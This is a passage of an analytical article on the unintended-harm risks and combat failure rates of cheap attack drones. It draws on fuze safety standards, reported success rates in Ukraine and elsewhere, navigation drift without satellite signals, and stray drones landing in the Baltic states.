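If the unintended-harm rate is h, an army that launches n weapons should expect nh harmful events. In the earlier example, one missile had about the same chance of hitting a target as a salvo of seven drones, so attacking ten targets takes ten missiles or 70 drones. If h is 1 per cent for both weapons, the expected number of harmful events is 0.1 with missiles and 0.7 with drones. The chance of at least one is about 10 per cent with missiles and about 50 per cent with drones.

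To keep the total at 0.1, the drone's rate would have to fall to 0.1/70, or about 0.14 per cent. So although each drone can miss much more often than the missile, it can be only one-seventh as likely to harm someone by mistake.

Launching the drones one at a time and stopping once the target is hit reduces this burden. Ten targets then take about 33 drones on average, compared with 11 missiles used in the same way, so the drone needs to be only three times safer per launch than the missile. Raising each drone's hit rate from 30% to 60% also helps, because a salvo of three is then enough, and the expected number of harmful events over ten targets falls from 0.7 to 0.3. A buyer who looks only at cost per hit will therefore spend too little on accuracy.

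Weapons engineers have reasoned this way for decades. A fuze sets off a munition's warhead, and US and NATO rules allow no more than one fuze in a million to arm before its arming sequence begins. Gladstone traces the reasoning to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre. According to the minutes, the proper goal was "a reasonably good chance that no deaths would occur" in firing the whole stockpile of a munition. Under that goal, each round has to be safer if the stockpile is larger. The participants favoured two independent safety features. If each fails once in 2,500 times, both fail together once in 6.25 million.

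If each drone had a one-in-a-million chance of arming accidentally, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that none of the roughly 200,000 drones planned under Drone Dominance would do so. If 1 per cent of launches caused unintended harm, launching them all would produce about 2,000 harmful events, and even a rate of 0.14 per cent would produce about 280. A one-in-a-million limit on mistaken attacks in combat would be unreasonable, because any weapon that attacks things will sometimes attack the wrong one, whereas a fuze can stay safe in storage without making the weapon less useful. But the method of setting a limit for the whole stockpile and working back to a limit for each drone applies equally well to mistaken attacks.

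### Why the drones might still be the safer choice

The comparison so far assumes that a harmful event is equally bad with either weapon, but many small drones carry much smaller warheads than missiles do. If a stray missile kills six people on average and a stray drone kills one, the expected deaths over ten targets are nearly equal, at 0.6 for missiles and 0.7 for drones. This argument is strong when the danger is a blast in a crowded street, but weaker when a drone flies straight into a minibus, because a warhead that can disable an armoured vehicle can kill everyone in the minibus. It also doesn't apply to drones with large warheads, such as the Shahed.

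Drones also keep soldiers away from the enemy. If a drone unit saves ten soldiers who would have died attacking at close range, and kills one through a malfunction, the army is better off. This is a strong argument for tolerating some friendly fire, although the crews may disagree. It is a much weaker argument for tolerating harm to civilians, who take on part of the risk while the soldiers get the benefit.

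Artillery may be a fairer comparison than missiles. An army without enough missiles would often shell the target instead, and unguided shells can land far from where the gunners aimed. Suppose each target takes 30 shells, and each shell has a 1 per cent chance of hurting a bystander. Attacking ten targets would then cause three harmful events on average, compared with 0.7 for the drones. The Department of Defense directive does not apply to unguided munitions, so a strict reading could prevent troops from using an imperfect drone but still allow them to use less accurate artillery.

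This is probably the best defence of cheap drones, but it depends on the army actually giving up the shelling. Drones also make it worthwhile to attack targets that nobody would have shelled, such as a lone motorcyclist, and those attacks add to the total harm. Shells mostly land near the aiming point, so a commander can keep fire well away from a hospital, but an autonomous drone searching for vehicles may hit the wrong target several kilometres from where anyone expected an attack.

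Finally, an operator can call off a drone after launch, which is impossible with a shell. To offset the extra launches in the ten-target example, operators would have to stop six in every seven attacks that were about to cause unintended harm. That may be realistic with a clear picture and a steady radio link, but a drone with terminal guidance can continue its attack after the link fails, when the operator can no longer stop it. If jamming cuts the link in half the attacks, even perfect operators can prevent only about half the harm, which leaves 0.35 expected events, compared with 0.1 for the missiles. Armies most want autonomy where jamming is heavy, and operators there can call off the fewest attacks.

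### One cheap part, three kinds of failure

Engineers often cannot save money on the parts that cause losses and spend it on those that cause harm, because the same parts can cause both. With a poor camera, a drone may fly into a tree, lose sight of a tank in smoke, or produce an image so blurred that the recognition software classifies a tractor as a tank. A processor that overheats may stop the flight controls. If it slows down instead, the drone may steer too late and miss its target, or fly past the edge of its assigned area before it registers its position. A faulty fuze can fail to explode at the target or explode beside the launch crew.

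The same fault can lead to different kinds of failure, depending partly on where the drone is and what is below it. If the motor stops over an empty field, the drone is lost, but over a friendly trench it may fall on the soldiers with a live warhead. Saving money on the motor is safe only if another part, usually the fuze, keeps the warhead from exploding when the drone falls.

This connection also makes crashes useful evidence. If ten drones crash because their cameras freeze in cold weather, the same fault may cause an eleventh to hit a bus. But someone has to recover the wreckage or flight data to find the cause, and an army that routinely writes off cheap drones has little reason to do so.

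### Turning harm into loss

Engineers can design a drone so that, when something goes wrong, it is more likely to be wrecked than to hurt someone. This is called fail-safe design, and it usually makes the drone miss its target more often.

*MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the American fuze safety standard, sets different limits for different stages of a munition's life. Before the arming sequence starts, it allows one failure in a million. Between the start of arming and a safe distance from the launcher, it allows one premature arming in a thousand. It also calls for detailed analysis and testing of any software that can remove a safety feature. These limits protect friendly forces and end once the munition is a safe distance from the launcher, so they do little for people near the target. Requiring a safe distance also restricts how a drone can be used, since one that arms only after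 300 metres is useless against an enemy 200 metres away.

*MIL-STD-1316E* requires electrically fired fuzes to lose their firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure or the end of their armed life. A dud still contains its explosive, but it is less likely to go off. A self-destruct timer can destroy the warhead as well. If one drone in ten fails to explode and the timer works nine times in ten, one launch in a hundred leaves a live warhead behind, provided the two failures are independent. If a dead battery caused the dud and also powers the timer, the timer will fail too. The standard calls on designers to guard the mechanism that discharges the firing energy against such shared faults. A timer can also destroy a working drone just before a target appears, and the drone needs a safe place to explode.

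Another method is to limit where and when the drone may attack. The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or ask the operator for input. If the radio link is down, it can only end the engagement. A small area keeps the drone away from a nearby village, but it also lets a tank escape by driving a few hundred metres. The limit is only as accurate as the drone's navigation, because a drone that has the wrong position for itself will apply the boundary in the wrong place.

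Recognition software normally gives each object a confidence score, and the drone can also abort when that score is below a threshold the developers chose. Suppose 1,000 drones each find one vehicle, 900 of them tanks and 100 civilian. The figures below are invented, but they show the trade-off between missing tanks and attacking civilian vehicles.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
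| Tanks attacked by 1,000 drones | 800 | 600 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked by 1,000 drones | 30 | 5 |
| Drones needed to attack 800 tanks | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked in the process | 30 | about 7 |

The strict threshold gives up a quarter of the attacks on tanks, so the army has to launch a third more drones to make up the difference. It still attacks far fewer civilian vehicles. In general, if the threshold changes the hit rate from p to p′ and the harm rate from h to h′, it reduces the total harm for a given number of hits only if

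h′/p′ < h/p.

A stricter confidence threshold reduces the harm per target hit only if it prevents a larger share of the harmful attacks than of the useful ones. If the software's confidence scores are just as high when it is wrong as when it is right, a threshold that halves the useful attacks also halves the harmful ones. To hit the same number of targets, the army then launches twice as many drones and does the same amount of harm.

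When the threshold does work, cheap drones make caution affordable. The 333 extra drones cost $333,000 and spare about 23 civilian vehicles, or roughly $14,000 per vehicle. With $100,000 missiles, the same caution would cost about $1.4 million per vehicle. An army that can afford to lose drones to jamming can also afford to lose some to aborted attacks. However, a drone that aborts endangers its crew if it flies home with a live warhead and may become a dud if it lands in a field, so it needs a fuze that can return to a safe state.

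Caution is much more likely to let a target escape when there is no time for another attempt. In the earlier example of a tank approaching a trench, the tank got through six attacks about 12 per cent of the time. If a strict threshold cuts the hit rate by a quarter, that rises to about 22 per cent. A commander facing such a tank might reasonably choose a lenient threshold if civilians have left the area, and a strict one on a road that they still use.

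## How often cheap drones fail in combat

Most of the FPV drones that Ukrainian crews flew in 2024 never reached their targets. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, put the failure rate at 60 to 80 per cent, so 20 to 40 per cent arrived. The 30 per cent hit rate in the earlier examples is in the middle of that range.

Official Ukrainian figures cover far more flights but include only hits, not failures. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* gives the defence ministry's total for 2025 as 819,737 strikes, all confirmed by drone video. The ministry's own *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) reports almost as many for 2026 by June. ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026) gives nearly 180,000 for May alone, 12.7 per cent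 more than in April. The increase may come from better drones or simply from more of them.

Dividing these hits by the number of flights does not give a reliable success rate. Militarnyi's *Syrskyi* reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, counted 293,800 drone combat missions in February 2026, and the May figures imply about 160,000 hits in April. The ratio is 54 per cent, but the months differ, some of the missions were probably reconnaissance, and a bomber drone can hit several targets on one flight. Drones' share of all strikes does not show how often they fail either. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put that share at 95 per cent, but an army could reach it with very unreliable drones if it launched enough of them.

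### One team's count

The most detailed public count comes from one FPV team in the Donbas, where Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded in 43 per cent of sorties. The success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent if the total includes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. The team must therefore have declined between 43 and 115 requests for every 100 sorties it flew.

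About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, which crews usually discovered while preparing them for launch. In about 10 per cent of sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead did not explode. Two more success rates can be calculated from these figures, assuming that nobody repaired the faulty drones and that Jajcay did not count them as sorties.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts that succeeded |
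|---|---|
| A strike requested by commanders | 20–30% |
| A drone prepared for launch | about 32% |
| A sortie flown | 43% |
| A sortie in which the drone hit the target | about 81% |

All four percentages describe the same team and the same drones. An officer ordering stock needs the hits per drone delivered, while soldiers waiting for support care about the hits per request. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 81 per cent. RUSI's figure of 20 to 40 per cent concerns drones that reach their target, and the nearest equivalent for Jajcay's team is well above it, at about 53 per cent. The team may have been better than average or had easier targets, and Jajcay does not say how many sorties the percentages are based on.

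The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit. Jajcay estimates that at most one sortie in ten was the kind of precision strike that justifies an FPV drone. Each sortie used about $500 of materiel, so the team spent around $1,160 per hit and at least $5,000 per precision strike. A mortar shell costs less than $100, and Jajcay could not remember a target beyond mortar range.

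### Why FPV drones fail

If Jajcay's categories do not overlap, his sorties ended as follows.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| The drone hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| It hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered with it | at least 3% |
| Other causes | up to 10% |

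Jamming and interference caused 37 of the 57 failures in every 100 sorties, or about two-thirds. The enemy was responsible for most of those 37, but cheap components made them more likely. The drones used unencrypted analogue radios that worked on only a handful of frequencies, and as many as a dozen teams might compete for them. A team could wait half an hour for a free channel. If two drones flew on the same channel, at least one usually crashed.

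People also caused some of the radio failures. Commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating in the target area. Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers switched them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was.

Jamming is a common-cause failure, meaning it can defeat many drones at once, so the 43 per cent average success rate combines very different conditions. Jajcay writes that flying became effectively impossible when jammers were on. Enemy jamming defeated 31 per cent of sorties, and the team succeeded in about 62 per cent of the rest (43 of every 69).

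The "other causes" include flat batteries and pilots who missed their targets or flew into trees and power lines, which even experienced pilots did routinely. The basic Ukrainian course lasted about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job. Their drones had no compass or satellite receiver, so a navigator gave the pilots directions by voice. Near the ground, hills and buildings could block the signal, so a pilot might have to aim the drone from above and hope its momentum would carry it to the target.

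Bad weather accounts for few of the failed sorties because it stops drones from taking off. Wind, rain, snow and fog all grounded the team's drones. Darkness, which lasts about 14 hours a day in the Ukrainian winter, also grounded them unless the team had a night-vision model. These were scarce and cost twice as much.

### Defective deliveries

Jajcay's estimate that a quarter of drones could not take off is lower than the best-known Ukrainian claim about unusable deliveries. In September 2025 Serhii Sternenko, who runs a large charity that supplies drones, said that up to 60 per cent of the FPV drones bought by the state were unusable or needed major reworking. *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking* (Haladei, 2025) reports that he blamed delivery delays of one to six months and a system in which the General Staff told the ministry which drones to buy. His figure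 did not come from an audit, and it is not a defect rate, because a drone can become useless without a manufacturing defect if the enemy changes its jamming while the drone sits in a warehouse. On the day Sternenko made the claim, the defence ministry said its new purchasing procedure had saved about 511 million hryvnias while keeping quality high, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Scandal with state procurement of FPV*.

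Some defects were allegedly deliberate. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, accused the director of a private company of fitting 1,000 FPV drones with poor cameras and video transmitters and stealing almost a third of the $395,000 contract. Buying at the lowest price can also leave troops with poor drones, even without fraud. Ukraine's defence industry association warned that a purchase of hundreds of thousands of drones controlled by fibre-optic cable could supply troops with the cheapest models, which were unfit for combat. It asked for compulsory quality control, as Censor.NET reported in *NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones*.

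Warheads can also be defective, including those on larger drones. In April 2026 Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, complained publicly that his units had used six FP-2 drones, each with a 100-kilogram warhead, to destroy a Russian command post that should have needed two. All six could still be counted as hits. The FP-2's designer had explained that its maker, Fire Point, buys its warheads from other companies and that one in every 20 is cut open to check the batch, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. That check would catch a fault shared by every warhead but could easily miss a less common one. If ten warheads in a batch of 100 were bad, cutting open five at random would miss all ten about 58 per cent of the time.

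Ukraine has since tied its purchases more closely to results. The General Staff now chooses drones from a ranking based on combat data, and units can order equipment with points they earn for confirmed hits, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). This should push the worst models out of the market. It may be less useful for finding out why a drone failed, because crews have much less reason to document crashes than hits.

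### Long-range drones and air defences

Long-range drones fail even more often than FPV drones, mainly because Russia shoots them down. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) found that when Ukraine sent 100 to 150 drones against a well-defended site, around ten reached it. Their small warheads often did damage that Russia could repair quickly. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, Ukraine spent between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrived. The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian officers in October 2025. Data from the Ukrainian armed forces similarly show that fewer than 10 per cent of munitions reached a target across the whole campaign.

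These averages depend heavily on what Ukraine chooses to attack. Russia cannot defend every site, and Ukraine has become good at finding undefended ones that contain flammable material. Against hardened sites, Ukraine has often sent more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the air defences before sending cruise missiles or larger drones. The averages still count drones lost while exhausting the defences as failures.

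Estimates from 2026 are higher. Unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) said that 10 to 12 per cent of Ukrainian long-range drones were hitting their designated targets, compared with 3 to 5 per cent of Russian Shaheds. A Ukrainian officer quoted by Defence Blog said that 20 to 30 per cent of the Ukrainian drones got past air defences. Both estimates could be right if about half of the drones that get through miss their targets. Success rates also vary by model, and that of Ukraine's FP-1 may be recovering after a "long and steep decline", according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*.

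Even the manufacturer may not know whether a long-range drone hit its target. After an attack on a Russian port in June 2026, Fire Point's chief designer told Janes that the company had confirmed hits on four warships by video and nine other hits by telemetry. One drone sent its last signal about 100 metres from its target, which is good evidence that it arrived but not that it hit anything. Janes saw evidence of damage to only one of the four warships.

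Estimates for Russia's drones vary just as much. Ukrainian air force officials said that about 15 per cent reached their targets between April and June 2025, up from 5 per cent in the first quarter, according to Petriv's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*. Hit rates also depend on whether decoys are counted. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* put that month's highest daily hit rate at 45 per cent of all drones launched, but at 72.5 per cent, on a different day, when it counted only strike drones. It also found that Shaheds generally did worst in mass attacks, perhaps because Russia includes more decoys in them, although large salvos might be expected to overwhelm defences.

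Russia has also introduced faster, jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of them. Some of the other 45 per cent may have crashed or strayed instead of hitting their targets.

### What terminal guidance changed

Radio problems cause so many FPV failures that software able to finish an attack without a radio link should help a great deal. CSIS's March 2025 paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the most widely quoted estimate. In that estimate, autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch of the flight, raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Crews could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

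CSIS based its paper on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell this software. It reports that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a particular point on the target. That may be enough against a group of soldiers but not against a tank, which a small warhead has to hit in the right place. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits a rise from 20 per cent but not from 10 per cent.

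The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for FPV drones, reports a similar improvement. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 per cent, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Azhnyuk has an interest in the result, and a brigade that tries new equipment early may also have better pilots. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the same newspaper that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

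Jajcay's figures suggest roughly what is possible. If software had saved every sortie that his team lost to jamming and interference, and warheads had failed as often as before, the success rate would have risen from 43 to about 73 per cent. So 70 to 80 per cent is possible, but only if the software saves almost every drone that loses its signal, or also prevents many of the pilots' mistakes. The increase would be much smaller than CSIS's, because Jajcay's team started from a higher rate.

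Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), a review based on public statements and combat footage, describes this as a serious problem. The head of one Ukrainian drone company said that Russia was placing jammers along the front line, where they could cut the link soon after launch. Another developer, who had tested drones with terminal guidance for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target for it to work. The software had trouble following moving targets, though it normally worked on fixed-wing drones.

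The two think tanks also disagree about range. CSIS reported that software could recognise targets from an average of one kilometre in combat, but the developer in the Institute for the Study of War's review said that FPV cameras could not do so at 500 metres. Better cameras could explain part of the difference. Range matters because a drone that can lock on from a kilometre away is much more likely to do so before it comes within range of a jammer near the target.

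The technology has since spread. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance became common on FPV drones in 2025 and that fixed-wing drones with it began attacking Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026. Axe thinks terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Such wide use makes the harshest judgments of 2025 look out of date, but it does not show that 80 per cent of the drones hit their targets.

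Terminal guidance software can justify its price with a hit rate far below 80 per cent. The Fourth Law's module costs about $70, which adds 14 per cent to the cost of a $500 sortie, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20 to 23 per cent. Armies therefore have good reason to buy terminal guidance long before anyone has accurately measured its benefits or studied how often it hits the wrong target.

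Fibre-optic cable is the main alternative. A drone that trails a cable is immune to jamming and its pilot keeps control to the end, but the cable can snag or tangle, and in 2025 a drone with ten kilometres of it cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. If cable had raised the success rate of Jajcay's team from 43 to 73 per cent, that would not quite have justified doubling the cost of a sortie. A similar result would have more than justified it for a team that started at 20 per cent.

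### Expensive weapons fail too

Expensive weapons can also become much less effective once an enemy learns to stop them. Ukraine first used GMLRS, an American satellite-guided rocket fired from a ground launcher, in the summer of 2022. According to Ukrainian military data cited by RUSI, close to 70 per cent of the rockets hit their targets that year. The rate fell to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and was often close to 8 per cent in 2025, as Russian crews learned to track the rockets and shoot them down. At that rate, Ukraine needed about twelve rockets per hit, compared with fewer than two in 2022.

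Larger missiles have had similar trouble. Ukrainian officers told RUSI that destroying one air defence radar could take up to ten ATACMS ballistic missiles, and that Russia often intercepted more than half of the Storm Shadow cruise missiles in an attack. Good intelligence, electronic warfare and a mix of weapons can bring hit rates back up, but attacks that combine them take longer to prepare.

Flamingo, a large Ukrainian cruise missile, also performed poorly at first. RazomUA's *FP-5 Flamingo* reports that of 23 launches verified by an analyst, six missiles reached the target area and two hit the facility. The hit rate in its headline is 33 per cent, apparently calculated from the six arrivals, but the rate for all 23 launches is 9 per cent.

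| Ukrainian weapon | Period | What was counted | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones | 2025 | Arrivals at defended sites | 7–10% | Officers interviewed by RUSI |
| Long-range drones | Mid-2026 | Hits on the designated target | 10–12% | Unnamed sources |
| Long-range drones | Mid-2026 | Drones that got past air defences | 20–30% | One officer |
| GMLRS | 2022 | Hits | about 70% | Ukrainian military data |
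| GMLRS | 2025 | Hits | often about 8% | Ukrainian military data |
| Flamingo | To early 2026 | Hits on the facility | 9% | 23 verified launches |

Some expensive weapons are still very hard to stop. By late October 2025 Russia had fired 939 Iskander and Kinzhal ballistic missiles at Ukraine, which had intercepted only 227, or 24 per cent, according to Wired-Gov's *Iskander*. They are protected by their speed and the shortage of defences that can catch them. A cheap drone can also do well for a while against an enemy that has no defence against it, so any hit rate needs a date. By 2025, the 2022 hit rate for GMLRS was wrong by a factor of nearly nine.

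### American one-way drones in the war on Iran

The United States first used its own cheap one-way drone in combat on 28 February 2026, at the start of its war on Iran. The drone, LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), is a reverse-engineered version of the Iranian Shahed-136, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). DefenseScoop reports price estimates ranging from $10,000 to $55,000.

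No reliable public figure shows how often LUCAS succeeds. US Central Command fired the first drones mainly at fixed targets such as command posts, air defences and launch sites, but did not disclose how many, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. conducts first combat use of LUCAS kamikaze drone*. *The American Shahed* (Prentis, 2026) reports that the command announced more attacks with one-way drones in July.

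Iran has claimed three losses of US LUCAS drones. Its army said it shot one down over the port of Bandar Abbas on 25 October, and Iranian state media said another had come down in July. The United States had not confirmed the October loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) reported it. Press TV's *Iranian Army shoots down US LUCAS drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) added a third claim on 23 November. Even if all three claims are true, a loss rate can't be calculated without the number of flights.

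### Harm that the counts leave out

Almost none of these counts record unintended harm. Ukraine's official totals depend on video of a successful strike, but a pilot whose video link fails usually cannot see where the drone comes down. This could have happened on more than a third of the sorties Jajcay's team flew. His figures count the drones lost to jamming but do not record whether any landed on a house or a friendly trench.

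Warheads failed to explode at the target in about 10 per cent of sorties, twice the share in the earlier example of a warhead left in the grass. At that example's injury rate, these duds would add 0.2 percentage points to the unintended-harm rate. Drones that jamming brought down with their warheads intact would add more.

Unintended harm becomes public mainly when it is too conspicuous to hide or someone happens to film it. RUSI mentions that Russian air defence crews, who operate some of the world's most expensive equipment, shot down friendly aircraft and a civilian airliner. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. That counts as a miss, but the same error beside a busy road could have killed someone.

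The Institute for the Study of War collected reports of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025. It calls the collection an illustrative sample because many strikes went unreported or could not be verified. The collection cannot be used to calculate a rate of unintended harm, because it covers attacks on civilians rather than malfunctions and lacks the number of launches.

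## Navigation failures and stray drones

Governments keep a fairly careful count of one kind of failure, foreign drones that stray into their airspace. Estonia recorded 39 Ukrainian drones on 12 days in 2026, and six fell on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The usual explanation is Russian jamming, which deprives a drone of its satellite position, and spoofing, which gives it a false one. How far the drone then strays depends largely on how well it can navigate without satellites.

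### Dead reckoning, cameras and maps

A drone without a satellite signal can estimate its position by dead reckoning, which means taking the last known position and adding every movement since. The cheapest method uses inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. The software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance, so a small constant error in an accelerometer grows with the square of time. If that error is b, the position after t seconds is wrong by about

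½bt².

If a drone navigates by inertial sensors alone, a constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts it 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. This calculation overstates the error on flights of an hour or more. Gyroscope errors make the drift worse because they give the software a slightly wrong tilt, so it counts part of gravity as forward acceleration.

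Visual odometry uses a camera instead. Software tracks how features on the ground shift between frames and calculates how far the drone has moved. The error then grows mainly with distance flown, and usually much more slowly. But *SASGeo* (2026) notes that even a system that combines a camera with inertial sensors drifts unless something gives it an absolute position.

Software can correct a drone's estimated position by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images and finding the place that fits best. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) explains that this corrects accumulated drift, which better dead reckoning can only slow down. However, a false match can shift the calculated position by several kilometres in one step.

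Inertial sensors also help to detect spoofing. If the satellite receiver reports a sudden jump of five kilometres and the accelerometers register no matching movement, the software can ignore the receiver. But gradual spoofing is hard to distinguish from ordinary sensor drift. The worse the sensors, the further a spoofer can shift the drone unnoticed.

### Drift over a long flight

Suppose a drone flies for five hours at 180 kilometres an hour, covering 900 kilometres, with no satellite signal from the start. The error rates below are assumptions, and all the errors push the drone in the same direction.

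| Navigation method | Assumed error | Distance off course at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed sensor and compass | Unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres per second | 90 km |
| Airspeed sensor and compass, no wind | Compass wrong by 2 degrees | 31 km |
| Visual odometry | 2% of distance flown | 18 km |
| Visual odometry with a map match every 50 km | 2% of distance since the last match | Up to 1 km, plus any error in the match |

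In practice, a weather forecast would let the drone correct for some of the wind, and random errors would partly cancel out. If the drone lost its satellite signal only for the last 100 kilometres, the first three errors would be one-ninth as large.

These distances matter near a border. The Russian oil port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine has attacked repeatedly, is about 25 kilometres from Estonia, according to Reuters' *Estonia says drone enters from Russia, hits power station, ERR reports* (2026). On a 900-kilometre flight to the port, a sideways error of less than 3 per cent of the distance flown would be enough to put a drone in Estonia.

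### Snow, water, darkness and old maps

Camera-based navigation tracks visible features, and fresh snow or calm water has very few. Waves provide more, but they move, so the software may mistake their motion for the drone's. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes simulator tests of two established systems that build a map during flight. Both performed much worse beyond one kilometre. One lost track of its position over featureless ground, and the other could not handle speeds above two metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog. Attack drones fly many times faster, so they need methods designed for high speeds and long distances.

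An ordinary camera records very little in darkness. A thermal camera can still capture the ground, but its picture looks quite different from a daytime satellite photograph. *SASGeo* lists several things that make it harder to match the camera's picture to a map, including season, lighting, altitude, viewing angle, type of sensor and age of the map. A map made in summer may therefore be a poor guide in January, even where there are plenty of houses and roads. Flying low to avoid radar also makes matching harder, because below about 25 metres the camera records walls and the sides of trees, while the satellite image shows roofs and treetops.

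Shelling can also flatten the buildings a drone uses to match its view to a map, so maps go out of date fastest where the fighting is heaviest. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) tested navigation on aerial images of places that had changed over time and of places with severe structural changes. Systems that kept only one estimate of their position could drift and carry on with "undiminished confidence". A method that tracked many possible positions, with a probability for each, did better. This method also helps over repetitive terrain, where one view may fit dozens of places on the map.

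Software that detects when an armed drone is lost can call off the attack, which may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy. *SASGeo* proposes a similar safeguard, which rejects a map match when the evidence for it is weak, but it tested only the matching of map features, on synthetic data. Rejecting a doubtful match also leaves the drone drifting until it finds a better one.

### What better sensors cost

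The inertial chips in small drones cost a few dollars. Units accurate enough for long flights without satellites typically cost thousands of dollars, and the best aircraft systems cost around $100,000. Whether one is worth buying depends on the drone. Adding a $10,000 unit to a $35,000 Shahed raises the price by 29 per cent, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 10 to 13 per cent. Adding the same unit to a $1,000 FPV drone would multiply the price by 11, which could not be justified even if the hit rate rose from 30 to 100 per cent, because that would only multiply the number of hits by about 3.3.

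Cameras and software are usually better value for a cheap drone, although night vision doubled the price of the drones Jajcay's team flew. Map-matching software costs almost nothing to copy, but it needs a capable processor and recent images of the route.

Judged by cost per hit, a sensor that kept stray drones out of Estonia would be worth nothing unless it also helped drones hit more targets in Russia.

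### Stray drones around the Baltic in 2026

When navigation fails, a drone that comes down in a lake or an empty field is only lost, but one that hits a house causes unintended harm. The drone's instructions affect which outcome is more likely. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates will dive on the wrong place, where there is often nothing to hit, while one that searches for vehicles may find some there and steer into them.

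Most of the documented cases from 2026 were losses. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, covers the first crashes. European Pravda's *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia* (2026) and the German broadcaster DW cover crashes from later in March.

| Date | Place | What happened | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
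| 23 March | Near Lake Lavysas, Lithuania | Drone crashed | Probably Russian electronic warfare (OSW) |
| 25 March | Dobročina, Latvia | Drone crashed | Probably the same (OSW) |
| 25 March | Auvere, Estonia | Drone hit a power station chimney | Prosecutors could not establish the circumstances |
| March | Finland | Drones crashed | Prime minister suggested Russian jamming |
| 31 March | Lake Peipus and near Hammaste, Estonia | Two drones fell | Officials thought drones had gone off course |
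| 19 May | Near Umbursi and Kamari, Estonia | Romanian aircraft shot down a drone | No specific cause given |
| 24 August | Near Aakre, Estonia | Residents or officials found wreckage | Time of entry unknown |
| 11 November | Near Krabi, Estonia | Drone arrived after crossing Lithuania and Latvia | No confirmed explanation |

The Auvere strike is the clearest case of unintended harm, although Reuters reported no injuries and no damage to the power station. Estonian prosecutors closed their investigation in October. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that they found no grounds to believe anyone had attacked Estonia deliberately, but could not determine the drone's origin because too little of it survived the collision and explosion. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, nevertheless counts the drone as Ukrainian.

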